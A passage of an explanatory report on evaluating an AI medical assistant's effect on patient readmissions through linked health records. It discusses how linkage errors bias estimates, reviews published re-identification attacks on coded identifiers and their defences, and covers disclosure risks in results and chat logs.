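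The first two rows have almost the same total, so checking the overall infection count would not distinguish them. But when the errors were concentrated at one hospital, that hospital seemed to have far fewer infections, and standard matching overstated the difference between hospitals by 98%. Imputation, which had worked well with random errors, overstated it by 112%. If hospital A had introduced the assistant and hospital B had not, careless record-keeping at B could look like harm from the assistant.

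These results come from simulations with severe match errors, and the researchers calculated the match weights from the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Errors in the weights could make results on real data worse.

In *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017) simulated hospital readmission, an outcome closer to the doctors' own. They used error patterns from 30,000 English hospital records of infants, children and young adults to create files in which 8.8% of patients were readmitted within a year. Linking the files with standard match weights found 79% of the true matches and gave a readmission rate of about 7.4%. When errors in the health number tended to occur in records that also had other errors, the estimate fell to 6.9%, more than a fifth below the true rate.

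The most extreme real example comes from rural Tanzania. In *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data*, Rentsch, Harron and colleagues (2018) compared how soon people registered for HIV care after being diagnosed at a clinic or in a village survey. Fieldworkers had identified the true matches for 405 people, often by going through possible records with the patient in person. People diagnosed at a clinic registered at 4.98 times the rate of those diagnosed in the survey (95% confidence interval 3.34 to 7.42).

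The researchers then matched the same people by computer, using name, birth date, village and other details. Accepting the best candidate for each person produced 405 matches, of which 157 were wrong, a false-match rate of 39%. The estimated ratio fell to 2.76. Stricter cut-offs reduced the false-match rate to 10% but left only 106 people. The ratio was then 1.70, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 16.87, too wide to show whether the true ratio was above or below 1.

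No cut-off gave the correct estimate. The effect was so large that it still appeared at the looser cut-offs, but Rentsch and colleagues note that a smaller one might have disappeared. If an AI assistant raised readmissions by a fifth, that increase would be much harder to detect than a fivefold difference. However, few hospital files in rich countries have false-match rates close to 39%.

### Who goes missing

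People with less stable lives and less complete records are often harder to match. Harron and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which the chance of a missed match varied with age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and health. Among the mothers and babies, 68% of correct matches had a white ethnic background, compared with 56% of the unmatched babies. Unmatched babies were also more likely to be premature or to have a medical condition, so a study of harm could lose the patients most at risk.

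These patterns differ from place to place. In the 30,000 English records, identifier errors were less common among Asian patients than among white ones. Infants had the most errors, largely because 83% of their records had no postcode. In Los Angeles, double surnames such as Smith-Jones were the most common reason coded matching missed pairs that Care Everywhere had found. Evaluators therefore have to check which groups are missed in their own files, rather than assume they are the same groups missed elsewhere.

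The mother-and-baby study also shows how failing to match people can create a false finding. In the full data, Black and white mothers were about equally likely to have certain complications of delivery (odds ratio 0.98). When Harron and colleagues used a strict rule that matched fewer than half the babies, Black mothers seemed to have 20% lower odds of these complications, and the result was statistically significant. The rule was less likely to match Black mothers and mothers with complications, and it missed too many Black mothers who had complications. This happened even though 99.9% of the rule's matches were correct, so high precision alone does not prevent this kind of error.

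### Correcting for errors

If the doctors know the error rates, they can sometimes work backwards. Let *s* be the share of real readmissions that the matching finds, and *f* the share of patients without a readmission to whom it gives a false one. Then

true risk = (observed risk − f) / (s − f)

Correcting an observed death rate of 1.19% with the error rates from the prison study would give a rate of about 1%. This correction, a form of *quantitative bias analysis*, assumes that people whose outcomes are already known have the same error rates as everyone else. Deaths in prison, for instance, may be easier to match than deaths after release because the prison has the dead person's details.

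The doctors would also need a separate error rate for each group. Suppose they saw risks of 1.6% and 0.95%, as in the third row of the readmission table, and knew only that the matching finds about 87.5% of readmissions on average. Dividing both risks by 0.875 raises them but leaves their ratio at 1.68, so the bias caused by the difference in error rates between the groups remains.

When nobody knows the error rates, the doctors can try a range of plausible ones. Say each group has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them unmatched, and the matched patients have a risk of 2% if they were told to wait and 1% if they weren't. If the corresponding risks for unmatched patients were 1% and 2%, the overall risk ratio would be 1.73. If they were 4% and 1%, it would be 2.2. The doctors could then say that advice to wait probably raises the risk, even under unfavourable assumptions, but not by exactly how much.

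*Weighting* makes matched people stand in for similar people whom the matching missed. If 80% of older patients matched, each matched older patient counts as 1.25 patients. *Multiple imputation* fills in the missing outcomes several times, using what is known about each patient, and combines the results. Both methods usually assume that matched and unmatched patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk. If older patients who moved in with their children are both harder to match and sicker than other older patients, adjusting for age alone won't fully correct the estimate.

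Prior-informed imputation adds the evidence from possible matches. If it is uncertain whether a user is the patient who came back with an infection, standard matching either accepts or rejects the link. This method instead combines the probability of a match with the patient's other risk factors and carries the uncertainty into the final result. In real intensive care data, it brought the infection count to 1,481, close to the true 1,496. But it failed badly in the simulation with errors concentrated at one hospital, so researchers still need to find out where the errors are.

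The linkage unit could also calculate different match weights for different groups. In the simulation of readmissions, linkage using weights that took account of age, sex and ethnicity found 97% of true matches and gave an estimated rate of 8.7% to 8.8%. Weights calculated for each hospital worked about as well. Calculating weights by group requires a sample of true matches large enough to measure the errors in every group. The linkage unit would also need each patient's ethnicity or hospital, which the separation of roles may have been designed to keep from it.

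Changing the study design is sometimes simpler than making a statistical correction. A *case-control study* compares people who had the outcome with people who did not. For this design, Harron and colleagues suggest accepting only very secure matches as cases, using people without even a weak match as controls, and leaving out everyone in between. This reduces misclassification, but the study can't measure how common the harm is, and its results may still be biased if secure matches are more common in one exposure group.

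### Correct matches with missing outcomes

Even perfect matching can't find a readmission that is missing from the outcome holder's files. The missing record looks the same as a missed match in the results, but better codes or a lower cut-off won't recover it.

Linked records can still have large gaps. Yang and colleagues compared the records of *All of Us* participants with insurance claims, and 95% of eligible participants had a match. They counted the diagnoses, procedures and medicines that each source recorded between 2011 and 2021. Of about 179 million entries, 59.4% fell in months when only one of the two sources had any activity for that patient. The total counts an event twice if both sources recorded it, so the share of distinct events in such months would be higher.

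Not every entry is an important event, and an event dated a few days apart in the two files could fall in different months. Yang and colleagues also had no complete record to check either source against. Even so, the 95% match rate would greatly overstate how complete the outcomes were, because more than 40% of the matched participants had no hospital records in the programme, often because they had not given permission or their hospital had not yet sent the data.

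The two kinds of loss multiply. If the matching finds 95% of patients and the register contains 80% of their readmissions, the study will find only 76% of readmissions (0.95 × 0.80).

Coverage also varies between groups. Insurance claims can miss people without insurance and care that patients pay for themselves. In *All of Us*, hospital records were relatively richer for people who enrolled through the veterans' health service, while claims were relatively richer for older people and those on low incomes. A study based on one hospital's records will miss more harm among users than among non-users if younger patients use the assistant more and are also more likely to seek care elsewhere.

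The advice itself could affect coverage. A patient who was told to wait and became very ill may lose faith in the hospital group and go to a competitor. The group's own files would then record her as healthy, and the assistant would look safer than it is. The regional register would include her treatment at the competitor, but not if she had gone to stay with her daughter in another region. To include patients treated in other regions, the doctors would need another register and another round of matching, which would add its own errors.

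## How coded identifiers and linked records have been traced to people

Each register the doctors add brings in another organisation that sends or receives coded patient details. If someone can work out whose details they are, the study exposes those patients. Researchers have worked this out for several kinds of code, mostly in tests on voter lists or invented people, where they already knew the right answers.

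An attacker usually needs something to compare the codes with. *A Taxonomy of Attacks on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Vidanage, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case in which the attacker has the coded file and a list of named people from a similar population, such as a phone directory or a voter register. The attacker may well work for the linkage unit, which receives the codes in order to link the records. Recovering a name is easier than identifying a person. Someone who learns that a code stands for "Berg" still has to find out which Berg it is, so a high success rate for names can overstate how many people are exposed.

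### South Korean identity numbers

*De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data* (Sweeney and Yoo, 2015) describes how coded registration numbers were de-anonymized without a list of names. The numbers came from prescription records of South Koreans who had died. The records omitted names and addresses, and letters replaced the digits of each person's 13-digit registration number. The file resembled data that IMS Health, a US company, collected on millions of living patients. About 1,200 doctors and 900 other people had sued the company over this data collection in 2013, and it replied that nobody could reasonably decode the numbers.

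Sweeney and Yoo had only the coded numbers and the public rules for making registration numbers. A registration number contains the person's birth date, sex and place of birth, and its last digit is calculated from the others. These rules leave few digits that each letter in the code can stand for, since a month, for instance, can begin only with 0 or 1. Sweeney and Yoo decoded all 23,163 numbers by reasoning, with the help of a spreadsheet. A program that relied only on the final digits then produced the same key. In 23,161 of the decoded numbers, the final digit matched the one calculated from the others. One of the two exceptions belonged to a foreign resident, whose number follows different rules, and the other seemed to be a data error.

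A 2011 data breach exposed the names and registration numbers of 35 million South Koreans. Someone with that list could have used the decoded numbers to put names to many such prescriptions.

Sweeney and Yoo recommended replacing the letters with a strong hash, which can't be directly reversed. They warned that this may not be enough for short numbers, because Sweeney had earlier hashed every possible US Social Security number in seconds and used the results to look up the original numbers. They also suggested that countries could issue random numbers that contain no birth date or check digit. Replacing South Korea's numbers would have cost an estimated 2.6 billion US dollars.

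### Repeated patterns in Bloom filters

Common names and fragments produce common bit patterns in a Bloom filter. *A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (Vidanage, Christen and colleagues, 2020) summarises the attacks that exploited this. In most attacks, the attacker had the coded file and a list of names from a similar population, and could guess which details the codes contained.

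| Attack | What made it possible | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A flaw in how the original method chose the bits | The 934 most frequent of 7,580 German surnames |
| 2015 | The same flaw, in filters that held several details | 44% of the values in 100,000 filters |
| 2017 | Full knowledge of the method, including the secret key | 77% of the values in nearly 470,000 US voter records |
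| 2019, frequent filters | Common names produce common filters | The most frequent first names and surnames in a large database |
| 2019, frequent fragments | Common fragments leave common patterns, even in filters that differ | About 35,000 values, exactly or in part, from 220,000 filters |

Attacks based on frequency work best on common names, which limits the damage because a code that turns out to mean "Müller" could belong to thousands of people. Far fewer candidates remain once an attacker has also recovered the first name and street. In medical records, by contrast, unusual details make a patient easy to recognise.

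In response, researchers proposed putting several details into one filter, mixing in extra secret text, or flipping some of the bits at random. These measures make the patterns harder to find but generally make matching less accurate. Combining several details in one filter did not stop the attack on frequent fragments.

### Similar names as a clue

Tabulation hashing and two-step hashing were meant to remove the repeated patterns. But a linkage unit that tolerates spelling mistakes must be able to measure how similar two records are, and an attacker can use those similarities too. For example, if Anna Berg is the only person on a voter list whose name resembles those of two Hannas, a Bergman and a Burg, then a record in the coded file that resembles four others in the same way is probably hers. A computer can compare thousands of these sets of similarities at once, which researchers call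 *graph matching*.

Culnane and colleagues used this idea in 2017 against a method from Britain's Office for National Statistics that combined keyed hashes with tables showing how similar the original names were. With the tables and a list of names, they recovered up to 93% of more than 390,000 records.

In 2020, Vidanage and colleagues extended the idea to any method that lets the linkage unit calculate similarities. They tested it on Bloom filters and the two newer kinds of hashing, using records of the Titanic's passengers, 25,343 fictitious Europeans and 100,000 North Carolina voters. On the passenger list, more than 80% of the attack's highest-confidence matches were correct for all three codes. Across all the fictitious Europeans, it correctly identified about 23% to 67%, depending on the code and how many details it included.

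These tests gave the attacker a great advantage, because the coded file and the list of names covered exactly the same people. Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022), in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*, attacked 4,000 coded records with lists that contained the same people plus a growing number of others. Every guess they counted was right when the list had no extra people, but none was right once the overlap fell below 90%, even though the list still contained everyone in the coded file.

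Records from a single neighbourhood were easier to attack, and some guesses were still right at an overlap of 88%. Heng and colleagues suspect this is because relatives share surnames and addresses. A local hospital's file would look more like these records than like a random sample. However, the researchers used the right answers to pick the best of 400 attempts for each test, and reported that one, so a real attacker should expect to do worse.

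They also found a simple defence: adding records for invented people, equal to a quarter of the coded file, cut the success rate from 100% to zero. They concluded that graph matching was a serious attack but not a reason to give up Bloom filters. One of them, Rainer Schnell, helped to introduce Bloom filters for record linkage in 2009 and co-wrote the paper on the 2020 attack.

Later research undermined that reassurance. Schäfer, Armknecht and Heng re-examined graph matching in 2024. By 2026, Armknecht and Schäfer wrote in *Breaking BAD?* that recent research had left every standard code of this kind insecure except the Bloom filter with *added diffusion*, which Armknecht, Heng and Schnell had proposed in 2023. In this version, each bit of the final code depends on several bits of the original filter, which obscures the similarities between records that are not close matches.

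Armknecht and Schäfer then broke that method too. Among four people called Anna Berg, Anna Lind, Peter Berg and Peter Lind, every first name and surname appears twice, so their four codes nearly cancel out when combined in a certain way. An attacker can find groups like this in both the coded file and the list of names, and use them to match records between the two. With the settings that the designers had recommended, the new attack identified 905 of 1,000 people, while ordinary graph matching identified two. With other settings, the new attack's success rate reached 91.6%.

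Armknecht and Schäfer invented the 1,000 people. They built the records from only 40 first names, 25 surnames and two cities to create many such groups, because the usual test files did not contain enough of them. The experiment therefore shows that the code leaks information, but it is weak evidence of how many patients someone could identify in a real hospital file.

Against their replacement, called SAUL, the new attack did no better than random guessing. On a test file of about 25,000 records, SAUL scored 97.7% for matching accuracy (a combination of precision and recall), compared with 96.4% for the broken version and about 99% for plain Bloom filters. They acknowledge that they haven't proved SAUL secure. Its predecessor was broken after about three years, so a code that resists today's attacks may not resist later ones. This matters most for files that someone could copy now and attack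 later.

Secure multiparty computation has a better record but is much slower. The linkage unit never receives a file of similarities to study, and Vidanage and colleagues knew of no attack on the method when they published their taxonomy in 2022.

Bloom filters for names looked like the most practical choice for the hospital group, and they may still be acceptable if a trusted linkage unit works under contract and deletes the codes once the matches have been checked. The group could follow the advice in Vidanage and colleagues' taxonomy by choosing its own settings instead of copying recommended ones, checking how many of its patients appear on public lists, and running the published attacks on its coded file before sending it.

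### Tokens that several people share

Tokens avoid the problem of similarities because two tokens are either identical or different. But Armknecht and Schäfer note that researchers broke the match-key tokens of Randall and colleagues within a year of publication. Simpler tokens, common in US health research, have a different weakness that grows with the size of the file.

*Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (Eliazar, Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when one organisation holds both the tokens and a few ordinary details about each patient. It assumes that the attacker can see sex, year of birth and the first three digits of the zip code, which de-identified files often keep, and has a large list of named people.

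Tokens shared by several people can reveal who those people are. Suppose a token combines first initial, surname, sex and date of birth, and three women in different parts of the country have the same one. The token is unreadable, but the file shows their birth year and three areas beside it. If only one group of three women on the voter list would share a token and match that birth year and those areas, an attacker can work out what the token stands for and use the areas to tell the women apart.

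Eliazar and colleagues tested six designs on a random sample of 25 million voters from Florida, North Carolina and Ohio. They excluded anyone identifiable from the ordinary details alone, so the percentages show only the risk the tokens add. The last column applies each design to the hospital group's patient, whom the provider lists as Annie Berg at her old address.

| What the token combines | People re-identified | Would Annie and Anna Berg match? |
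|---|---|---|
| Full name, date of birth, full zip code | 0.00% | No |
| Soundex of both names, date of birth, sex | 0.57% | Yes |
| Soundex of both names, date of birth | 0.81% | Yes |
| First initial, surname, date of birth, sex | 0.93% | Yes |
| First initial, surname, date of birth | 1.94% | Yes |
| Soundex of both names, first three digits of zip code | 45.23% | Only if she moved within the same area |

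The most detailed token is the safest, because hardly any two people have the same one. But it changes if a patient uses a nickname or moves, so a hospital that chooses it for privacy will miss more matches.

Tokens become easier to trace to individuals as the population grows, because more people share a token, whereas a larger population usually makes individuals harder to pick out. For most designs, the risk stayed below 1% up to about five million people. In a simulation of 250 million, it reached 10% to 20% for commonly used tokens. Incomplete overlap between the two lists protected patients less than it did against graph matching. With 50 million patients and a list of 200 million names, the attacker identified 2.9% of the patients, compared with 4.4% when the list contained exactly the same people.

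Giving each patient two tokens increased the risk of identification, because identifying someone through one token also reveals what the other stands for. Eliazar and colleagues tested this with the two token designs that the *All of Us* programme used to find its participants in insurance claims. The risk in that match was probably small because it involved fewer than half a million people. When tested alone, one of the designs exposed about 0.1% of 500,000 people.

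The best defence is to keep the tokens separate from the patients' other details. A third party that compares the tokens without seeing birth years or zip codes has no other details to combine with them. PCORnet and N3C were both designed so that one party compares the tokens and another handles the patients' details. Removing the year of birth from the file also made the attack almost useless, but most medical studies need patients' ages.

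Three of the five researchers work for HealthVerity, which did this kind of central matching for the two US surveys, so the company may benefit from the advice. That is no reason to dismiss the results, which other researchers can check by obtaining the voter lists and repeating the tests. The national figures are less certain than those for the three states because they are based on simulated people and on assumptions, such as that a given name is equally common everywhere.

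### What coding does not hide

Even an unbreakable code protects only the details it encodes. In *Information Leakage in Data Linkage*, Christen, Schnell and Vidanage (2025) examine what a curious or careless employee could learn from data that the organisation receives legitimately, leaving out deliberate attacks. They find that no existing arrangement for linking data prevents leaks to every party.

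Knowing that a record matched can reveal sensitive information about a person. In a common arrangement, the linkage unit tells each data holder which of its records matched, so that the holder sends payload data only for those people. If researchers link employment records to a register of HIV patients, whoever holds the employment records learns which people in them probably have HIV. A missing match can be just as revealing, because someone who does not appear among a country's taxpayers may not be paying tax.

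The hospital group's study could leak information in the same way. If the linkage unit compared the assistant's users with a file of readmitted patients and reported the matches, the provider would learn which of its users had been readmitted. If the unit used the full discharge list instead, the provider would learn almost nothing, because it already knows its users were discharged.

Another arrangement keeps data holders from learning which records match. Each holder sends payload data for everyone to a separate party, which joins the records that belong together. That party then also receives data about people who did not match, whom the ethics approval or their own consent may not cover. It can also learn something about whole groups, which Christen and colleagues call *group disclosure*. In one of their examples, 2% of all employment records match the HIV register, but 25% of bartenders'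 records do. The party could not name any patient from this, but an insurer or employer could use the figure against every bartender.

Analysts need the payload data, such as diagnoses, in readable rather than coded form. The joined data describe each person in more detail than either file did alone. A postcode, an age and a level of education may be enough to single someone out.

People can also get around the codes by sharing what they know. If a data holder gives the linkage unit its key, the unit can decode the other holder's patient identifiers as well. Christen and colleagues consider this one of the biggest weaknesses of current methods, and the 77% recovery from voter records in 2017 shows how much an attacker with the key can learn. Even without the key, a hospital employee could look up a politician's record number, and an employee at the linkage unit could then tell them what the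 linked record contains.

Christen and colleagues list boredom, boasting, money and blackmail among the motives for tracing records to people. They also mention the Netherlands, where a new regime took control of official statistics during the Second World War. Future managers or new laws could undo an organisation's promise about how it will use a linked file.

Christen and colleagues' recommendations are mostly about people and procedures. They say staff should be able to open only the files they need, and the system should record what they open. Even a file name such as "hiv-patients-london-2018-2020" can reveal too much. They also recommend a checklist called the *Five Safes*, which covers the project, the people, the data, the setting and the outputs. Coding the identifiers helps only with the setting.

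### Small numbers in the results

Published totals can expose people too. Suppose the hospital group reports that the assistant told four women over 90 to wait and that all four were readmitted within 30 days. A neighbour who knows that one of them used the assistant now knows that she was readmitted. The neighbour can learn this without finding her record because all four women had the same outcome.

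Two tables that are each safe to release can also expose information about one person when compared. If one report counts 212 readmissions across all the group's hospitals and a later report counts 211 with the smallest hospital left out, subtracting shows that the smallest hospital had one readmission, which belongs to a single patient. An operator that hides small counts therefore has to compare each new result with everything it has already released.

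Hiding small counts removes information, and a higher limit removes more. With a limit of 10 instead of the 100 in OpenAI's clean room, a report could show that 12% of a group of 84 patients were readmitted. Another option is to add a small random number to each count, which barely changes a count of 2,000 but can make a count of four meaningless.

### What people type

A conversation can identify its author even without a code or a linked register. A user might write that she teaches the only physics class in her village and that her husband came home on Monday with a new hip. Many people in the village could recognize her from these details, which software that removes names and phone numbers would leave in place.

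Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated through Clickworker. They found personal health data in 21.31% of the conversations and rated 3.62% as a high or extreme privacy risk, because of details such as a stigmatised illness or a precise location.

A language model assigned these ratings, and it did not work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa. Software had already replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders, so a provider's original logs would probably contain more identifying details. Zaman and Hoque rated how risky the conversations looked but did not try to identify anyone, so their figures show how much sensitive material is in the logs, but not how many donors a stranger could identify.

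The risk also builds up over time. Half of the donors had shared at least 75 conversations. A job mentioned in March, a clinic in June and a daughter's school in September may reveal little separately, but together they could identify one person. Studying only one conversation per patient would avoid much of this risk, but would miss advice that changed over several days.

### Labels and totals instead of text

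The evaluators could ask for less than the full text. They would then see less about each patient but could answer fewer questions.

| What the evaluators receive | What they can study | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in a secure environment | The exact symptoms and advice | Little, but they can read what patients wrote |
| Labels for each conversation | Advice by type and severity of symptom | Anything that nobody thought to label, and the chance to check the labels |
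| Totals for groups | Readmission rates in groups chosen beforehand | Most ways of allowing for differences between patients |

Labels that look anonymous separately may identify a person when combined. Suppose the provider labels each of its 20,000 users' conversations with one of two kinds of advice, ten kinds of symptom and three levels of severity. That makes 60 combinations, with an average of 333 people in each. Adding sex and eight age groups makes 960 combinations, with about 21 people in each. If the file also shows on which of the 30 days after discharge the conversation took place, there are 28,800 combinations, which is more than the number of users. Many people would then be the only one with their combination. Giving the week instead of the day would make fewer people unique, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the advice came before the patient got worse.

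A label can be more sensitive than the text it replaces. Zaman and Hoque also found that the notes ChatGPT saves about its users tended to turn passing remarks about symptoms into lasting diagnoses. For example, "I have felt low this week" might become "has depression". If a provider's labels had the same flaw, they would expose patients to more harm and give evaluators worse data.

Labels that are too coarse can hide the harm the doctors are looking for. Suppose patients the assistant tells to seek care have a 10% risk of readmission if their symptoms are severe and 2% if they are mild, and advice to wait raises each risk by half, to 15% and 3%. The assistant usually judges severity correctly, so it tells 900 of 1,000 severe cases to seek care and 900 of 1,000 mild cases to wait.

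| | Told to wait | Told to seek care |
|---|---|---|
| Severe symptoms | 15 of 100 readmitted (15%) | 90 of 900 readmitted (10%) |
| Mild symptoms | 27 of 900 readmitted (3%) | 2 of 100 readmitted (2%) |
| All patients | 42 of 1,000 readmitted (4.2%) | 92 of 1,000 readmitted (9.2%) |

An evaluator who received only the bottom row would conclude that advice to wait more than halves readmissions. Adding a severity label shows that the advice increases them. But the added rows also contain the small numbers that privacy rules tend to hide. A limit of 100 would remove every count of readmissions in the table, including the 15 among severely ill patients whom the assistant told to wait. Rare, dangerous mistakes will often be in small groups like this one.

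The doctors could avoid part of this conflict by having analysts do the comparison in a secure environment where the joined records are held. The analysts could use the severity labels, adjust for age and release a single estimate, such as the 50% increase in risk, with its margin of error. A few reviewers could also read a random sample of conversations there, with names removed, to check whether the labels are equally accurate for patients told to wait and patients told to seek care. Those reviewers would still see some patients' own words, so the group would have to tell patients this could happen.
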